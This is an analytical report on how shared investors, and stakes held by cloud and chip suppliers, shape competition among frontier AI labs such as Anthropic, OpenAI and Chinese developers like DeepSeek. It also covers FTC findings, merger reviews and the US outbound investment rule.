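Shareholders at an ordinary company can change managers' incentives through pay. If a chief executive's bonus depended on the value of the whole AI industry, she would have less reason to take business from rivals. But share-based pay usually has the opposite effect, because it rewards managers for the value of their own company. The founders' wealth is already tied to their own companies in the same way. Each Anthropic founder's 240 million shares were worth about $20 billion at the offer price. No bonus is likely to matter much next to that,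 even after the founders give most of it away, and outside shareholders don't have the votes to redesign the founders' pay.

An unhappy investor's last resort is to sell its shares. As Zinner points out about Anthropic's first days of trading, such sales move shares between investors and do not change how much the company raised. A falling share price hurts a company that wants to raise money or pay staff in shares, so the threat of selling is most serious for a lab that is short of cash. Index funds cannot credibly make this threat because they are not free to sell. An investor who does sell also gives up any influence that came with the stake, perhaps to a buyer who owns nothing else in the industry.

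### What shared investors did at other start-ups

Venture firms that back competing start-ups have been able to change what those start-ups do. In *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency*, Li, Liu and Taylor (2023) used data on individual drug projects and found that when competing drug start-ups shared a venture investor, the investor tended to hold back projects at the one that was behind, withhold funding from it and steer its research elsewhere. A second drug for the same disease takes sales from the first, so stopping one project protects the other and saves the shared investor the cost of a second set of trials.

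Common ownership is supposed to slow AI in much this way, with an investor in two competitors holding one of them back, but the drug investors held back the one that was behind. If AI investors behaved the same way, they would cut off a trailing lab and leave the leaders alone. That could still ease the race somewhat, because in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues each firm puts less into speed when there are fewer firms. It would also avoid some duplicated spending. But the leaders determine how quickly the most advanced models appear, and the drug investors gave their leaders no reason to slow down.

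Eldar, Grennan and Waldock (2020), in *Common Ownership and Startup Growth*, found that shared investors helped start-ups grow. A director normally has a duty to offer relevant business opportunities to the company, which makes it legally risky to serve on the boards of two start-ups in one industry. Starting with Delaware in 2000, several states let companies waive that duty. Because the states did this at different times, the researchers could compare start-ups before and after the change with start-ups not yet covered by such a law.

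After the change, venture firms invested more within a single industry and joined the boards of more start-ups there. Start-ups that shared an investor with others in their industry raised more money, failed less often and were more likely to end in a successful sale or listing. In the later published version, Eldar and Grennan attribute the benefit mainly to directors who served on several boards and could pass on what they learned.

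The two findings are compatible, because an investor with several start-ups in one field can share knowledge among them and still stop funding the one that has fallen behind. The growth result is a concern for slowing AI, though, since shared investors who pass useful knowledge between labs could speed up the whole group.

Neither effect should be strong at a lab with 300 investors. The venture firms in these studies often had large stakes and board seats, and they could refuse further funding to a start-up with few other sources of money. A fund with 0.2% of Anthropic has no such power, and Anthropic would hardly be affected if the fund stopped investing. The fund would also have little to gain from trying to influence the labs, since it would bear the whole cost of the effort but receive only 0.2% of any increase in their combined value.

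The drug results probably apply better to young AI companies that depend on one or two large backers. A venture firm that owned shares in OpenAI and led the funding of a new competitor could refuse to pay for the newcomer's next big training run, as the drug investors dropped their weaker projects. The newcomer might then turn to a different market or close, while OpenAI continued at its own pace.

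## Do stakes held by cloud and chip companies soften the race?

Stakes held by cloud and chip companies probably soften the race only a little. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each have some reason to compete less hard against a lab they partly own. Unlike venture investors, they don't need votes at the lab, because they would be changing their own conduct. But the labs have no matching reason to hold back against them. The companies also sell computing to the labs, and labs that race harder buy more of it.

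### Why the weight runs one way

Google's parent, Alphabet, has a claim on 13.4% of Anthropic's profit. If Google wins a contract that would have earned Anthropic a dollar of profit, Alphabet's shareholders lose 13.4 cents through that stake. Managers who serve those shareholders therefore put a profit weight of 0.134 on Anthropic.

Founder control cancels most of the influence of shared investors, but not this weight, because Alphabet itself owns the stake. Every Alphabet shareholder, including Larry Page and Sergey Brin, indirectly owns 0.134% of Anthropic for each 1% of Alphabet they hold, so the ratio is 0.134 whoever runs the company.

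Anthropic, however, places zero weight on Google's profits. It owns no part of Google, and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no vote, so Google cannot use them to make Anthropic's managers care about Google's profits.

| Investor | Lab | Investor's weight on the lab | Lab's weight on the investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Anthropic | 0.134 | 0 |
| Amazon | Anthropic | 0.146, or up to 0.236 with its notes | 0 |
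| Microsoft | OpenAI | 0.27 in October 2025, ≈0.23 now | 0 if Microsoft has no influence |
| Amazon | OpenAI | ≈0.06 | 0 if Amazon has no influence |

Amazon's true weight on Anthropic is probably nearer the higher figure. According to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Amazon's remaining notes convert into about 1.5 billion shares at roughly $3.37 each. Anthropic's shares sold for $83 in November, so the notes gain and lose value almost exactly as shares do. The main exception is that if Amazon's 12% ownership cap still prevents some notes from converting when they fall due, Anthropic would repay those notes in cash.

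Google's weight has less room to grow because its contract with Anthropic caps its stake at 15%, as Fortune (2026) reported in June. The weight could also shrink. Cape Fear Advisors counts 13.2 billion Anthropic shares today but 18.1 billion if every option, employee share and note becomes stock, which would reduce Google's present holding to just under 10%.

A weight of 0.134 on Anthropic changes Google's incentives only slightly. In the three-lab example from Gan's model, a year's head start brings a lab 22 percentage points, 11 from each rival. If Google gained that head start with Anthropic as one of the rivals, it would subtract 13.4% of Anthropic's 11 points, or about 1.5. The head start would still be worth about 20.5 points to Google, 7% less than if it had no stake. Amazon and Microsoft have larger weights, but their own models trail the leaders, so their restraint would slow the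 frontier less.

### What a supplier gains from a faster race

The profit weight leaves out the money that Google makes by selling computing to Anthropic. Suppose Anthropic spends an extra dollar on Google's computing. Google's gain is:

m + 0.134 × (r − 1) − d

Here m is Google's profit on the sale, r is what the dollar earns for Anthropic, and d is the profit that Google's own AI products lose as a result. If the dollar is wasted, r and d are both zero. In that case, with an invented margin of 30 cents, Google gains 30 cents as a supplier and loses 13.4 cents as a shareholder, so it is 16.6 cents better off. An investor with the same stake and no computing business would lose 13.4 cents.

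Suppose Anthropic spends a dollar on Google's computing and uses it to earn $1.50 from customers it takes from Google. If Google would have made 60 cents of profit from those customers, it ends up about 23 cents worse off, despite selling the computing. If Anthropic had won all of that business from OpenAI instead, Google would have been about 37 cents better off. Google therefore has good reason to welcome a race between Anthropic and OpenAI, provided it doesn't lose many customers to either.

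Chip companies have even more to gain from the race, because most of them have no rival chatbot to protect. Nvidia bought 0.91% of Anthropic in November and about 3.6% of OpenAI in February. It has also invested in xAI, according to Shishene Jing in the University of Chicago's ProMarket. An ordinary investor in all three labs would dislike paying for three similar training runs. But Nvidia sells chips for all three, so it gains if its profit on those sales exceeds its small share of the labs' costs.

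The same arithmetic applies to a fund that owns shares in both the suppliers and the labs. It gains from wasted spending when its share of the supplier, multiplied by the supplier's profit margin, is larger than its share of the lab. For example, an index manager with 7% of Nvidia, Amazon and Alphabet has an indirect claim on about 2% of Anthropic. If Nvidia keeps 60 cents of each dollar as profit, a dollar that Anthropic wastes on Nvidia's chips brings the manager 4.2 cents and costs it 2 cents. If the manager later bought 7% of Anthropic directly, the same dollar would cost it about 9 cents, and it would prefer restraint. Index funds may therefore have more interest in a slower race as they buy into the newly listed labs.

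Suppliers' interest in speed is weakened by two things. A catastrophe would hurt them along with everyone else, so they have a reason to want safe labs. They also earn money from the computing that labs use, which does not depend only on how fast the best models improve. In its February deal with Nvidia, OpenAI arranged for 3 gigawatts of capacity to run its models and 2 gigawatts to train them. A lab that paused training but kept selling its existing models would still need a lot of chips.

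Selling computing to a rival can soften competition even if the seller owns no shares in it. Jing reports that Anthropic agreed in April to buy $45 billion of computing from SpaceX, whose Grok models compete with Claude. If Grok took enough of Anthropic's customers, SpaceX might lose part of that contract when it came up for renewal. Jing suggests that SpaceX could avoid competing head-to-head to protect this income, but offers no evidence that it has done so.

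### Contracts that make slowing down expensive

Anthropic's cloud contracts require it to buy at least $121.3 billion of computing from Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion from Amazon by April 2036. Lichtenberg reports that it owes these sums "regardless of actual usage". Both commitments run from the spring of 2026, so they come to about $16.5 billion a year for Google and $11 billion for Amazon if Anthropic spreads the spending evenly. Anthropic also owes Microsoft at least $47.2 billion by June 2033.

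These minimums somewhat reduce the suppliers' interest in a race, because Google gets its $121.3 billion whether Anthropic hurries or not. But they make it costly for Anthropic to slow down. If it needed only half of a year's computing from Google, it would still owe about $8 billion for the unused half. Because Anthropic must pay for the computing anyway, using it costs very little extra. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that the company's customers can leave at any time while its own commitments stay fixed, so a fall in demand would sharply reduce its margins.

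Anthropic could use this computing to serve customers or do safety research instead of speeding up development. Sean (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic pays only as suppliers deliver the capacity, so the obligation builds up gradually. A lab would find it easier to slow down before it signed for the next few years of capacity.

Some of the suppliers' investments reward growth directly. In April 2026 Google committed up to $40 billion more to Anthropic, $10 billion immediately and $30 billion depending on milestones. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found in the contracts that Google can link the $30 billion to revenue targets and that part of Amazon's funding depends on computing capacity. Anthropic blacked out the targets, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding they are. The targets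 also matter less now that Anthropic has so much cash. But a lab that held back a popular model for a year would risk missing a revenue target, and Rijo describes no payment for waiting.

The chip designer Broadcom, by contrast, will accept up to $42 billion of notes, a form of debt, in place of cash rent for the chips it leases to Anthropic. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them while in breach of the agreement, and Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter. At 9%, a dollar of unpaid rent grows to about $1.56 in five years. Anthropic can use the chips now and pay later, but it will need higher revenue to repay the debt.

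### The November 2026 share sale

The seven suppliers that bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside its listing paid the same price as the public.

| Buyer | Amount | Share of Anthropic bought | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $10 billion | 0.91% | Cloud computing and its own AI chips |
| Nvidia | $10 billion | 0.91% | AI chips |
| AMD | $2.5 billion | 0.23% | AI chips |
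| Broadcom | $1 billion | 0.09% | Leased chips, at about $125.2 billion over five years |
| Micron | $1 billion | 0.09% | Memory for AI chips |
| Microsoft | $1 billion | 0.09% | Cloud computing |
| TSMC | $0.5 billion | 0.05% | Manufacturing of AI chips |

These suppliers together bought about 2.4% of Anthropic. For most of them, the shares matter far less than their sales to the company. Broadcom stands to collect about 125 times as much in rent as it paid for its shares, so it would lose far more from a smaller Anthropic than it could gain from weaker competition. AMD's purchase counts towards the $5 billion of Anthropic stock it may have to buy under a hardware supply agreement signed in July, so the investment is practically a term of the sale.

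Much of the money that cloud and chip companies invest in AI developers will probably return to them. Google's $10 billion would cover about seven months of Anthropic's minimum spending with Google. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue (the cost of providing its services) went to Microsoft. OpenAI announced computing deals with Amazon and Nvidia alongside their February investment, and said the funding would help it "move faster".

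Documents from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI suggest that Microsoft was thinking about its cloud business from the start. Sharma (2026), in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, quotes an email from Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, who doubted that OpenAI was close to a breakthrough but feared it would "ditch Azure for AWS" (leave Microsoft's cloud for Amazon's). Sharma, an economist who campaigns for stronger antitrust enforcement, believes that cloud and chip companies' stakes have dampened competition. But Scott's email is better evidence that Microsoft wanted to keep a customer than that it wanted less competition.

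### What the authorities found

The best evidence of softening comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents in January 2024. The resulting FTC staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), found that executives at one cloud company had agreed it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI when the company had already invested in a developer. This is the effect expected from a one-way weight, where the investor spends less on its own models because it already owns part of a developer.

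The FTC staff did not name the company, and the documents date from no later than September 2024. All three cloud companies were already developing their own models by then, and Google now competes at the frontier. Other documents in the study point towards a faster race. One cloud company saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive. Another document described a plan to train the company's models on its partner's outputs, which the company thought could speed up its own work. In a third document, the first reason listed for investing was the chance to sell cloud services.

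FTC staff used the term "circular spending" for money that cloud partners invest in developers and receive back as cloud fees. They also found that at least one developer could not release a new model through its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud. Such a rule might delay a release slightly, but it exists to protect the partner's sales. The staff did not assess whether any of the companies had broken the law or measure how the partnerships affected competition.

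The five commissioners voted unanimously to let the staff publish the report, but Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak objected to its section on possible future effects. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support such speculation and advised readers to skip that section. He still worried that large technology companies might control AI developers "to blunt any potential competitive threats". Neither side considered whether less competition might make AI development safer.

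Merger reviews have had little effect on these stakes. In *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure*, Vaithyanathan (2026) counted eight deals between AI labs and large technology companies that authorities in the UK, Germany, Brazil and the European Union had reviewed since late 2023. They found that nearly all fell outside merger law. The UK, for example, found no reviewable merger in Microsoft's deals with OpenAI and the French developer Mistral, or in Amazon's partnership with Anthropic. Brazil was the exception, ordering a review of Microsoft's deal with the start-up Inflection because it considered the arrangement an acquisition in substance.

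Merger authorities generally examine whether one company has gained control of another. But Google can hold back its own Gemini models without controlling Anthropic. A finding that an investor lacks control is good evidence that the lab puts little weight on the investor's profits, but it is not evidence of how much weight the investor puts on the lab's profits.

Even influence short of control could make a large difference in that reverse direction. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI's commercial policy, through its investment, its supply of computing and its licence to OpenAI's technology, but did not control the company. Suppose Microsoft had a tenth of the say over OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation had the rest, with 23% and 21% of the profits respectively. Microsoft receives all of its own profit, so the formula gives:

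w = (0.1 × 1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.23 + 0.9 × 0.21) ≈ 0.47

OpenAI would then value a dollar of Microsoft's profit at 47 cents. A fund with the same say would produce a much lower weight, because it owns only a small slice of each rival. The figure of a tenth is invented, and Microsoft's influence has probably fallen since the British review, as OpenAI has found other investors and suppliers. The weight would lead OpenAI to protect Microsoft's business in particular. It could hold back an office product that competed with Microsoft's and still race Anthropic and Google as hard as before.

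Anthropic warns shareholders in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", with conflicts of interest that are hard to foresee or prevent. It says these companies may put their own computing needs first, or those of other labs they have invested in, and may learn things from Anthropic's operations that help them compete. Lina Khan, who led the FTC when it began its study, told Axios that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

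A cloud company could therefore slow Anthropic without any shareholder votes by delivering less computing, but it would most likely do so to get ahead itself or to help another lab in its portfolio. Anthropic has some protection because it uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD and can move work between them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026). Jing, who worked on the FTC's study, raises a similar concern that Nvidia could favour the labs it has invested in, but knows of no public evidence that it has done so.

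Cloud companies also earn fees when customers buy Claude through their marketplaces. These sales made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If Gemini replaces Claude for one of these customers on Google's cloud, Google loses its fee as well as its 13.4% share of Anthropic's profit on the sale. The fee should make Google slightly less eager to replace Claude than its shareholding alone would, and it gives Google another reason to want Anthropic to sell more.

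### Do the stakes pay for more competitors?

Defenders of these investments can argue that there would be fewer competing labs without them. Amazon had put about $18 billion into Anthropic and Google about $23 billion before the listing, and many venture firms had turned Anthropic down in its early days. One company wrote in internal documents given to FTC staff that only a few developers would be able to build models better than the existing best, and that partnerships with cloud companies were an important way to get enough computing.

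The market for models looks competitive by the usual measure, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the industry's supply chain, puts the figure for models at about 1,150. It uses data from OpenRouter, a service that directs users' requests to different models, where the largest provider has a 19% share. But the measure treats Google and Anthropic as separate companies, so the score would be the same whether Google owned none of Anthropic or nearly half of it. Also, OpenRouter's users may not be typical.

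The stakes may also have held other competitors back. One cloud company wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed computing in short bursts, while the big partnerships were taking up much of the supply. Vaithyanathan expects fewer independent labs if the same three or four companies offer the quickest way to get money and computing.

The stakes clearly helped Anthropic reach the frontier, whether or not they increased the number of labs. That helps defend them in an antitrust case, but it counts against the hope that ownership will slow the race. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more competitors make the race faster. By funding a strong new competitor, Google may well have sped up the race more than its weight of 0.134 now slows it.

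## How far outside Western portfolios are the Chinese developers?

Chinese developers range from listed companies whose shares many Western pension funds already own to start-ups with no known American shareholder. Western investors can buy shares in Tencent and Alibaba on the stock market, but they cannot buy into DeepSeek as Google bought into Anthropic. They have little say at any Chinese developer, and in 2026 the Chinese government made the closed ones even harder to invest in.

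The table runs roughly from the most open developer to the least. A year in brackets marks an older figure.

| Developer | Status | Known holders | Can an American fund buy in now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Listed in Hong Kong | Prosus ≈23% (2025); founder Pony Ma ≈8% | Yes |
| Alibaba | Listed in New York and Hong Kong | Mostly funds; the founders' stakes are small | Yes |
| Baidu | Listed in New York and Hong Kong | Founder Robin Li, with over half of the votes | Yes |
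| Zhipu (Z.ai), MiniMax | Listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 | Founders, Chinese technology groups, venture and state funds | Yes |
| ByteDance | Private | Foreign investors ≈60%, employees ≈20% (2021) | Probably not |
| Moonshot | Private; has filed for a Hong Kong listing | Alibaba ≈36% (2024, lower now); Tencent, Meituan, China Mobile | Probably not until it lists |
| StepFun | Private when last reported; preparing a Hong Kong listing | Tencent, Shanghai state capital, ZTE | Probably not until it lists |
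| DeepSeek | Private | Founder Liang Wenfeng; a partnership of recent investors, 17.3% | No |

### The listed groups

Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu build their own AI models, Hunyuan, Qwen and Ernie. All three are in the main emerging-market indices, so the managers whose funds own part of Microsoft and Alphabet also own part of the Chinese companies. Anyone with a global index fund already owns a very small part of both American and Chinese developers.

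Prosus, a Dutch-listed company controlled by the South African group Naspers, has the strongest position of any Western investor at a Chinese developer. Naspers bought almost half of Tencent in 2001, and Prosus still has about 23%. Tencent gives each share one vote, and Prosus has long had directors on its board. But Prosus has no large known stake in an American frontier lab that would gain if Tencent slowed down, so a slowdown would only cost it money.

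SoftBank could have been a much better common owner of Alibaba and OpenAI. The Japanese group owned almost a quarter of Alibaba until 2022, then sold nearly all of that stake, and has since become one of OpenAI's largest investors. If it had kept its Alibaba stake, it would have had a strong financial interest in how the two companies competed.

### ByteDance

ByteDance, which owns TikTok and develops the Doubao chatbot, has had foreign investors from the start. The Wire China's *Who Really Owns ByteDance* (2020) traced its earliest funding to the Chinese affiliate of Susquehanna, an American trading and investment firm, alongside Chinese investors and the Israeli-Russian investor Yuri Milner. American and Japanese investors took larger shares later. By November 2021, global investors owned 60% of the company and employees 20%, according to Financial Times figures cited in The China Project's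 *TikTok is mostly owned by Americans*.

The Information's *ByteDance to Buy Back Shares at $400 Billion Valuation* reports that ByteDance plans to buy back up to $6 billion of shares from existing investors. If foreigners still own about 60% of the company, their stake is worth roughly $240 billion at that valuation, more than Google's holding in Anthropic was worth when Anthropic listed.

Some of these investors also own parts of American labs. General Atlantic, an American private equity firm, and Coatue both took part in Anthropic's September 2025 funding round, and Coatue has also invested in OpenAI. SoftBank's Vision Fund bought into ByteDance in 2018. These are among the clearest cases of the same investors owning frontier developers in both countries. Foreign investors also have seats on ByteDance's board. Osawa and Huang (2025) listed five directors, including Arthur Dantchik of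 Susquehanna, William Ford of General Atlantic and the French entrepreneur Xavier Niel. The China Project's older list included Coatue's founder, Philippe Laffont.

Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's founder, controls the company through shares with extra votes, even though he no longer has a board seat or an executive title. His control limits the influence of ByteDance's foreign investors, although they look powerful next to Anthropic's private investors, who elected only one director in seven. As at Meta, ByteDance puts zero profit weight on any American lab unless its founder himself owns part of that lab.

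The foreign share is also more likely to shrink than to grow. Early in 2026, General Atlantic set out to sell some of its shares at a price that valued the company at $550 billion, according to *ByteDance Valued at $550 Billion As Major Private Equity Investor Eyes Exit*. The later buyback price is about 27% lower. The lower price may mean that few buyers are left, though a company buying its own shares also has good reason to offer a low price. The $6 billion buyback covers only 1.5% of ByteDance at the lower valuation, so even if every seller were foreign, the foreign share would fall only from 60% to about 59%.

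### The start-ups

Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. By June their market values were close to HK$500 billion and HK$150 billion, or about $64 billion and $19 billion, according to DoNews' *阶跃星辰冲刺港股，起底第三股的底牌与悬念* (2026). Both were preparing second listings in mainland China.

Foreign funds can freely buy the shares that Chinese developers have listed in Hong Kong, and there should now be more to buy. 杨 (2026), in *消息称阶跃星辰最快周一申请赴港 IPO，估值或达 120 亿美元*, noted that early investors would be free to sell from July, when the restrictions on their shares ended. Index funds can buy the shares those investors sell, just as they will gradually replace the venture firms at Anthropic.

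StepFun, a Shanghai developer that puts its models into phones and cars, had hoped to be the third to list. It raised almost $2.5 billion in May, with money from ZTE, other hardware companies and Hong Kong Investment Corporation, which manages public money for the Hong Kong government, according to 凤凰网科技's *阶跃星辰被曝最快今日提交港股IPO申请，估值最高120亿美元* (2026). Tencent and a Shanghai state investment company had invested in earlier rounds, according to 智东西's *曝阶跃星辰或周一启动港股IPO！估值破800亿元* (2026). In June, StepFun was about to apply for a listing that could value it at up to $12 billion.

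Moonshot matters more for the frontier because its Kimi K3, released in July 2026, came close to the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It then raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $35 billion, according to *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose headline gives the valuation in Singapore dollars. Moonshot had hoped for $1 billion to $2 billion, and it immediately sought more money at a valuation of $50 billion. By early September it had filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing that could raise $3 billion. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) names Alibaba, Tencent, IDG Capital and HSG among Moonshot's investors. Until 2023, HSG was the Chinese arm of Sequoia Capital, which backs both OpenAI and Anthropic.

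A week later, Moonshot was considering a second listing in Shanghai. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (Ruberry, 2026) attributes this to the company's need for cash and the long queue of companies waiting to list in Hong Kong. Shanghai would be less open to foreign investors than Hong Kong, because mainland rules normally limit a single foreign investor to 10% of a listed company and all foreign investors together to 30%.

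DeepSeek took no outside money until June 2026. Li (2026) reports in *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* that the first round raised more than 50 billion yuan and valued the company at over $50 billion. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, supplied much of that money. Tencent and the battery maker CATL were the main outside backers, as Dina (2026) reports in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*.

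A second round followed within months. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* identified the investors from company registration records published in November. They invested through a partnership that owns 17.3% of DeepSeek, which the round valued at about $92 billion. Tencent and funds backed by CATL each contributed about 9.6% of the money, China Mobile and an entity under Citic Securities about 7.7% each, and the investment firm Monolith 7.2%. Tencent therefore bought about 1.7% of DeepSeek in this round, in addition to its stake from the first.

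Yicai's list names more than 20 investors, including a carmaker, a phone maker and a travel company, and none of them is American. Some of the venture firms on it have managed money for foreign clients in the past, so a few Western institutions might have a tiny indirect stake.

### Why the shares carry so little say

China limits foreign ownership of internet companies, so foreign investors who buy shares in ByteDance, Alibaba or Tencent do not directly own all of the Chinese business. Founders worked out a way around the limits more than 20 years ago. In ByteDance's version, according to The Wire China, its founder Zhang Yiming controls most of the shares of the company registered in China, and he set up other companies in Hong Kong and the Cayman Islands to take foreign money.

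In a typical arrangement, the Cayman company owns a subsidiary in China. The subsidiary signs contracts with a separate Chinese company, which belongs to the founders or trusted employees and has the licences that foreigners cannot hold. Under the contracts, the licensed company pays its profits to the subsidiary as fees, and its owners hand over their voting rights and promise to sell their shares on request. The foreign investors' claim on that part of the business depends entirely on the contracts, which they would have to enforce in Chinese courts against Chinese founders.

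The arrangement did not protect Yahoo and SoftBank at Alibaba. In 2011 Yahoo, which then owned about 43% of Alibaba, disclosed that the group no longer owned the payments business Alipay. Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, had moved it to a Chinese company he controlled, saying new licensing rules required this. Yahoo said it had learned of the transfer months after it happened. The two investors later negotiated compensation but did not get Alipay back. If a 43% shareholder could not keep one of Alibaba's most valuable businesses in the group, a fund with 1% is unlikely to have much effect on when Alibaba releases a model.

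Founders usually keep the votes as well. Robin Li has most of the votes at Baidu, and MiniMax listed with a class of shares that gives its founder extra votes. Alibaba gives each share one vote, but a group of its senior managers, the Alibaba Partnership, can nominate a majority of the directors. DeepSeek's first round sold at most about 15% of the company, and the second sold 17.3%, diluting the first-round stake to about 12%. The two rounds together come to less than 30%, and outside investors hold less than that because Liang bought much of the first round. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Liang repeatedly told investors he remained committed to building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most tasks, so anyone who wanted him to slow down was warned before investing.

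The Chinese government owns very few shares in these companies but has a lot of influence over them. In 2021 a state-backed investment company bought 1% of ByteDance's main subsidiary in China, along with the right to appoint one of its three directors. Government bodies have since taken similar 1% stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent. Officials seem to have wanted these "special management shares" mainly to supervise news and video, and there is little public evidence that they have used them to change how fast a company develops AI. But the ByteDance stake gives the state a formal say in the company's Chinese business, which is more than most of the foreign investors have, even though together they own 60% of ByteDance.

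### The Chinese labs' own common owners

Chinese labs also share owners with one another, possibly more than American labs do. The table lists some of the shared investors. Their stakes in Zhipu and MiniMax may have shrunk since July, when early investors became free to sell.

| Investor | Its own models | Other Chinese developers it has backed |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Hunyuan | DeepSeek, Moonshot, StepFun, Zhipu, MiniMax |
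| Alibaba | Qwen | Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax |
| Meituan (food delivery) | LongCat | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu |
| China Mobile (state-owned telecoms) | Jiutian | DeepSeek, Moonshot |
| IDG Capital (venture capital) | None | DeepSeek, Moonshot |
| CPE (private equity) | None | DeepSeek, Moonshot |

Tencent has invested in all five start-ups in this section while building its own models. Amazon is in a similar position, with stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI, but Tencent's known stake in DeepSeek is much smaller. The 1.7% from the second round gives Tencent a profit weight of only 0.017 on DeepSeek, and its first-round stake adds a little more.

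Alibaba's stake in Moonshot is far larger. Alibaba disclosed in 2024 that it had paid about $800 million for roughly 36% of the company. That gave Alibaba a weight of 0.36 on Moonshot, more than any American cloud company has on a lab today. Later rounds have diluted the stake, and Moonshot's prospectus should show by how much. Even if it has halved, Alibaba still has more reason to go easy on Moonshot than Google has to go easy on Anthropic. As with Google and Anthropic, the stake gives Moonshot no reason to go easy on Alibaba unless Alibaba also has a say in how Moonshot is run.

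The Chinese state is also a common owner, but of a different kind. China Mobile, China Telecom and Citic, all state-controlled, invested in DeepSeek's second round, directly or through an affiliate. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* counts some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions among the investors. Shanghai's government has money in StepFun. In principle, one owner could ask all of these labs to coordinate. But a government can pursue national standing and military strength as well as profit, and the formula doesn't account for those other goals. A government can also use laws and regulators to direct labs without owning shares in them.

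These shared owners might ease competition among the Chinese labs, but they have no comparable stake in American ones. The American labs are outside rivals to Tencent, which loses nothing when DeepSeek takes a customer from OpenAI.

### Funds that own developers in both countries

An owner needs stakes on both sides to care about the race between the United States and China. The very large public funds come closest to having them. Norway's sovereign wealth fund invests the country's oil revenue, and its manager estimates that it owns on average about 1.5% of every listed company in the world. It holds shares in Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, and also in Tencent and Alibaba. Because it buys listed shares, it could not own much of Anthropic or SpaceX before 2026, and it still cannot invest in DeepSeek.

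Temasek, a Singaporean state investment company, can also invest in private companies. In its 2025 review, it reported that 24% of its S$434 billion portfolio was in the Americas and 18% in China. It has held shares in Alibaba and Tencent for years, and it joined Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026. GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves, co-led that round but does not publish a full list of its holdings.

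Scottish Mortgage, a British investment trust open to the public, has long held both SpaceX and ByteDance. Since SpaceX absorbed xAI, the trust's shareholders have had small indirect stakes in the developers of both Grok and Doubao.

Abu Dhabi's AI investment company, MGX, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It also holds 15% of the joint venture that now runs TikTok in the United States, according to Yicai Global's *TikTok Sets Up US JV With China's ByteDance Owning Largest Single Stake*. But the venture covers TikTok's American operations, so MGX's stake gives it no claim on Doubao or ByteDance's other AI work.

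Index managers are the largest owners on both sides, and the profit-weight formula gives a rough idea of what their holdings could do. Suppose two managers each own 8% of Microsoft and 3% of Tencent, Prosus owns 23% of Tencent and its founder 8%, and thousands of tiny shareholders own the rest of both. If control follows shares, Microsoft's weight on Tencent is:

w = (2 × 0.08 × 0.03) ÷ (2 × 0.08²) ≈ 0.38

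Tencent's weight on Microsoft is much lower:

w = (2 × 0.03 × 0.08) ÷ (0.23² + 0.08² + 2 × 0.03²) ≈ 0.08

The managers have a smaller share of Tencent's votes, and they compete for influence there with Prosus and the founder, who own none of Microsoft in this example. So Microsoft would hold back far more for Tencent than Tencent would for Microsoft.

The formula can also give implausible answers. Alibaba has no shareholder with a block as large as Prosus's stake in Tencent, so the same arithmetic could give it a weight on Microsoft above 1, meaning its managers would care more about Microsoft's profits than their own. That is implausible while the Alibaba Partnership nominates most of the directors. If the formula treats the Partnership as having control, the weight falls to about zero. Founder control has the same effect at Alphabet, Meta, Baidu and ByteDance. Microsoft and Tencent are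 one of the few pairs where index funds could plausibly matter, and neither company has the leading models in its country.

### What American law allows

The US Treasury's outbound investment rule, in force since 2 January 2025, restricts American investment in Chinese companies that work on advanced chips, quantum technology or AI. The Treasury usually has no role in individual deals, so investors have to find out what the Chinese company does and decide which of the rule's categories the deal falls into.

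For AI, the category depends mostly on a model's purpose and how much computing went into training it. The U.S. Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) sets the following thresholds.

| The Chinese company develops an AI system that | The investment is |
|---|---|
| took more than 10²⁵ operations to train | Prohibited |
| took more than 10²⁴ operations to train, mainly on biological sequence data | Prohibited |
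| is exclusively designed, or intended, for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Prohibited |
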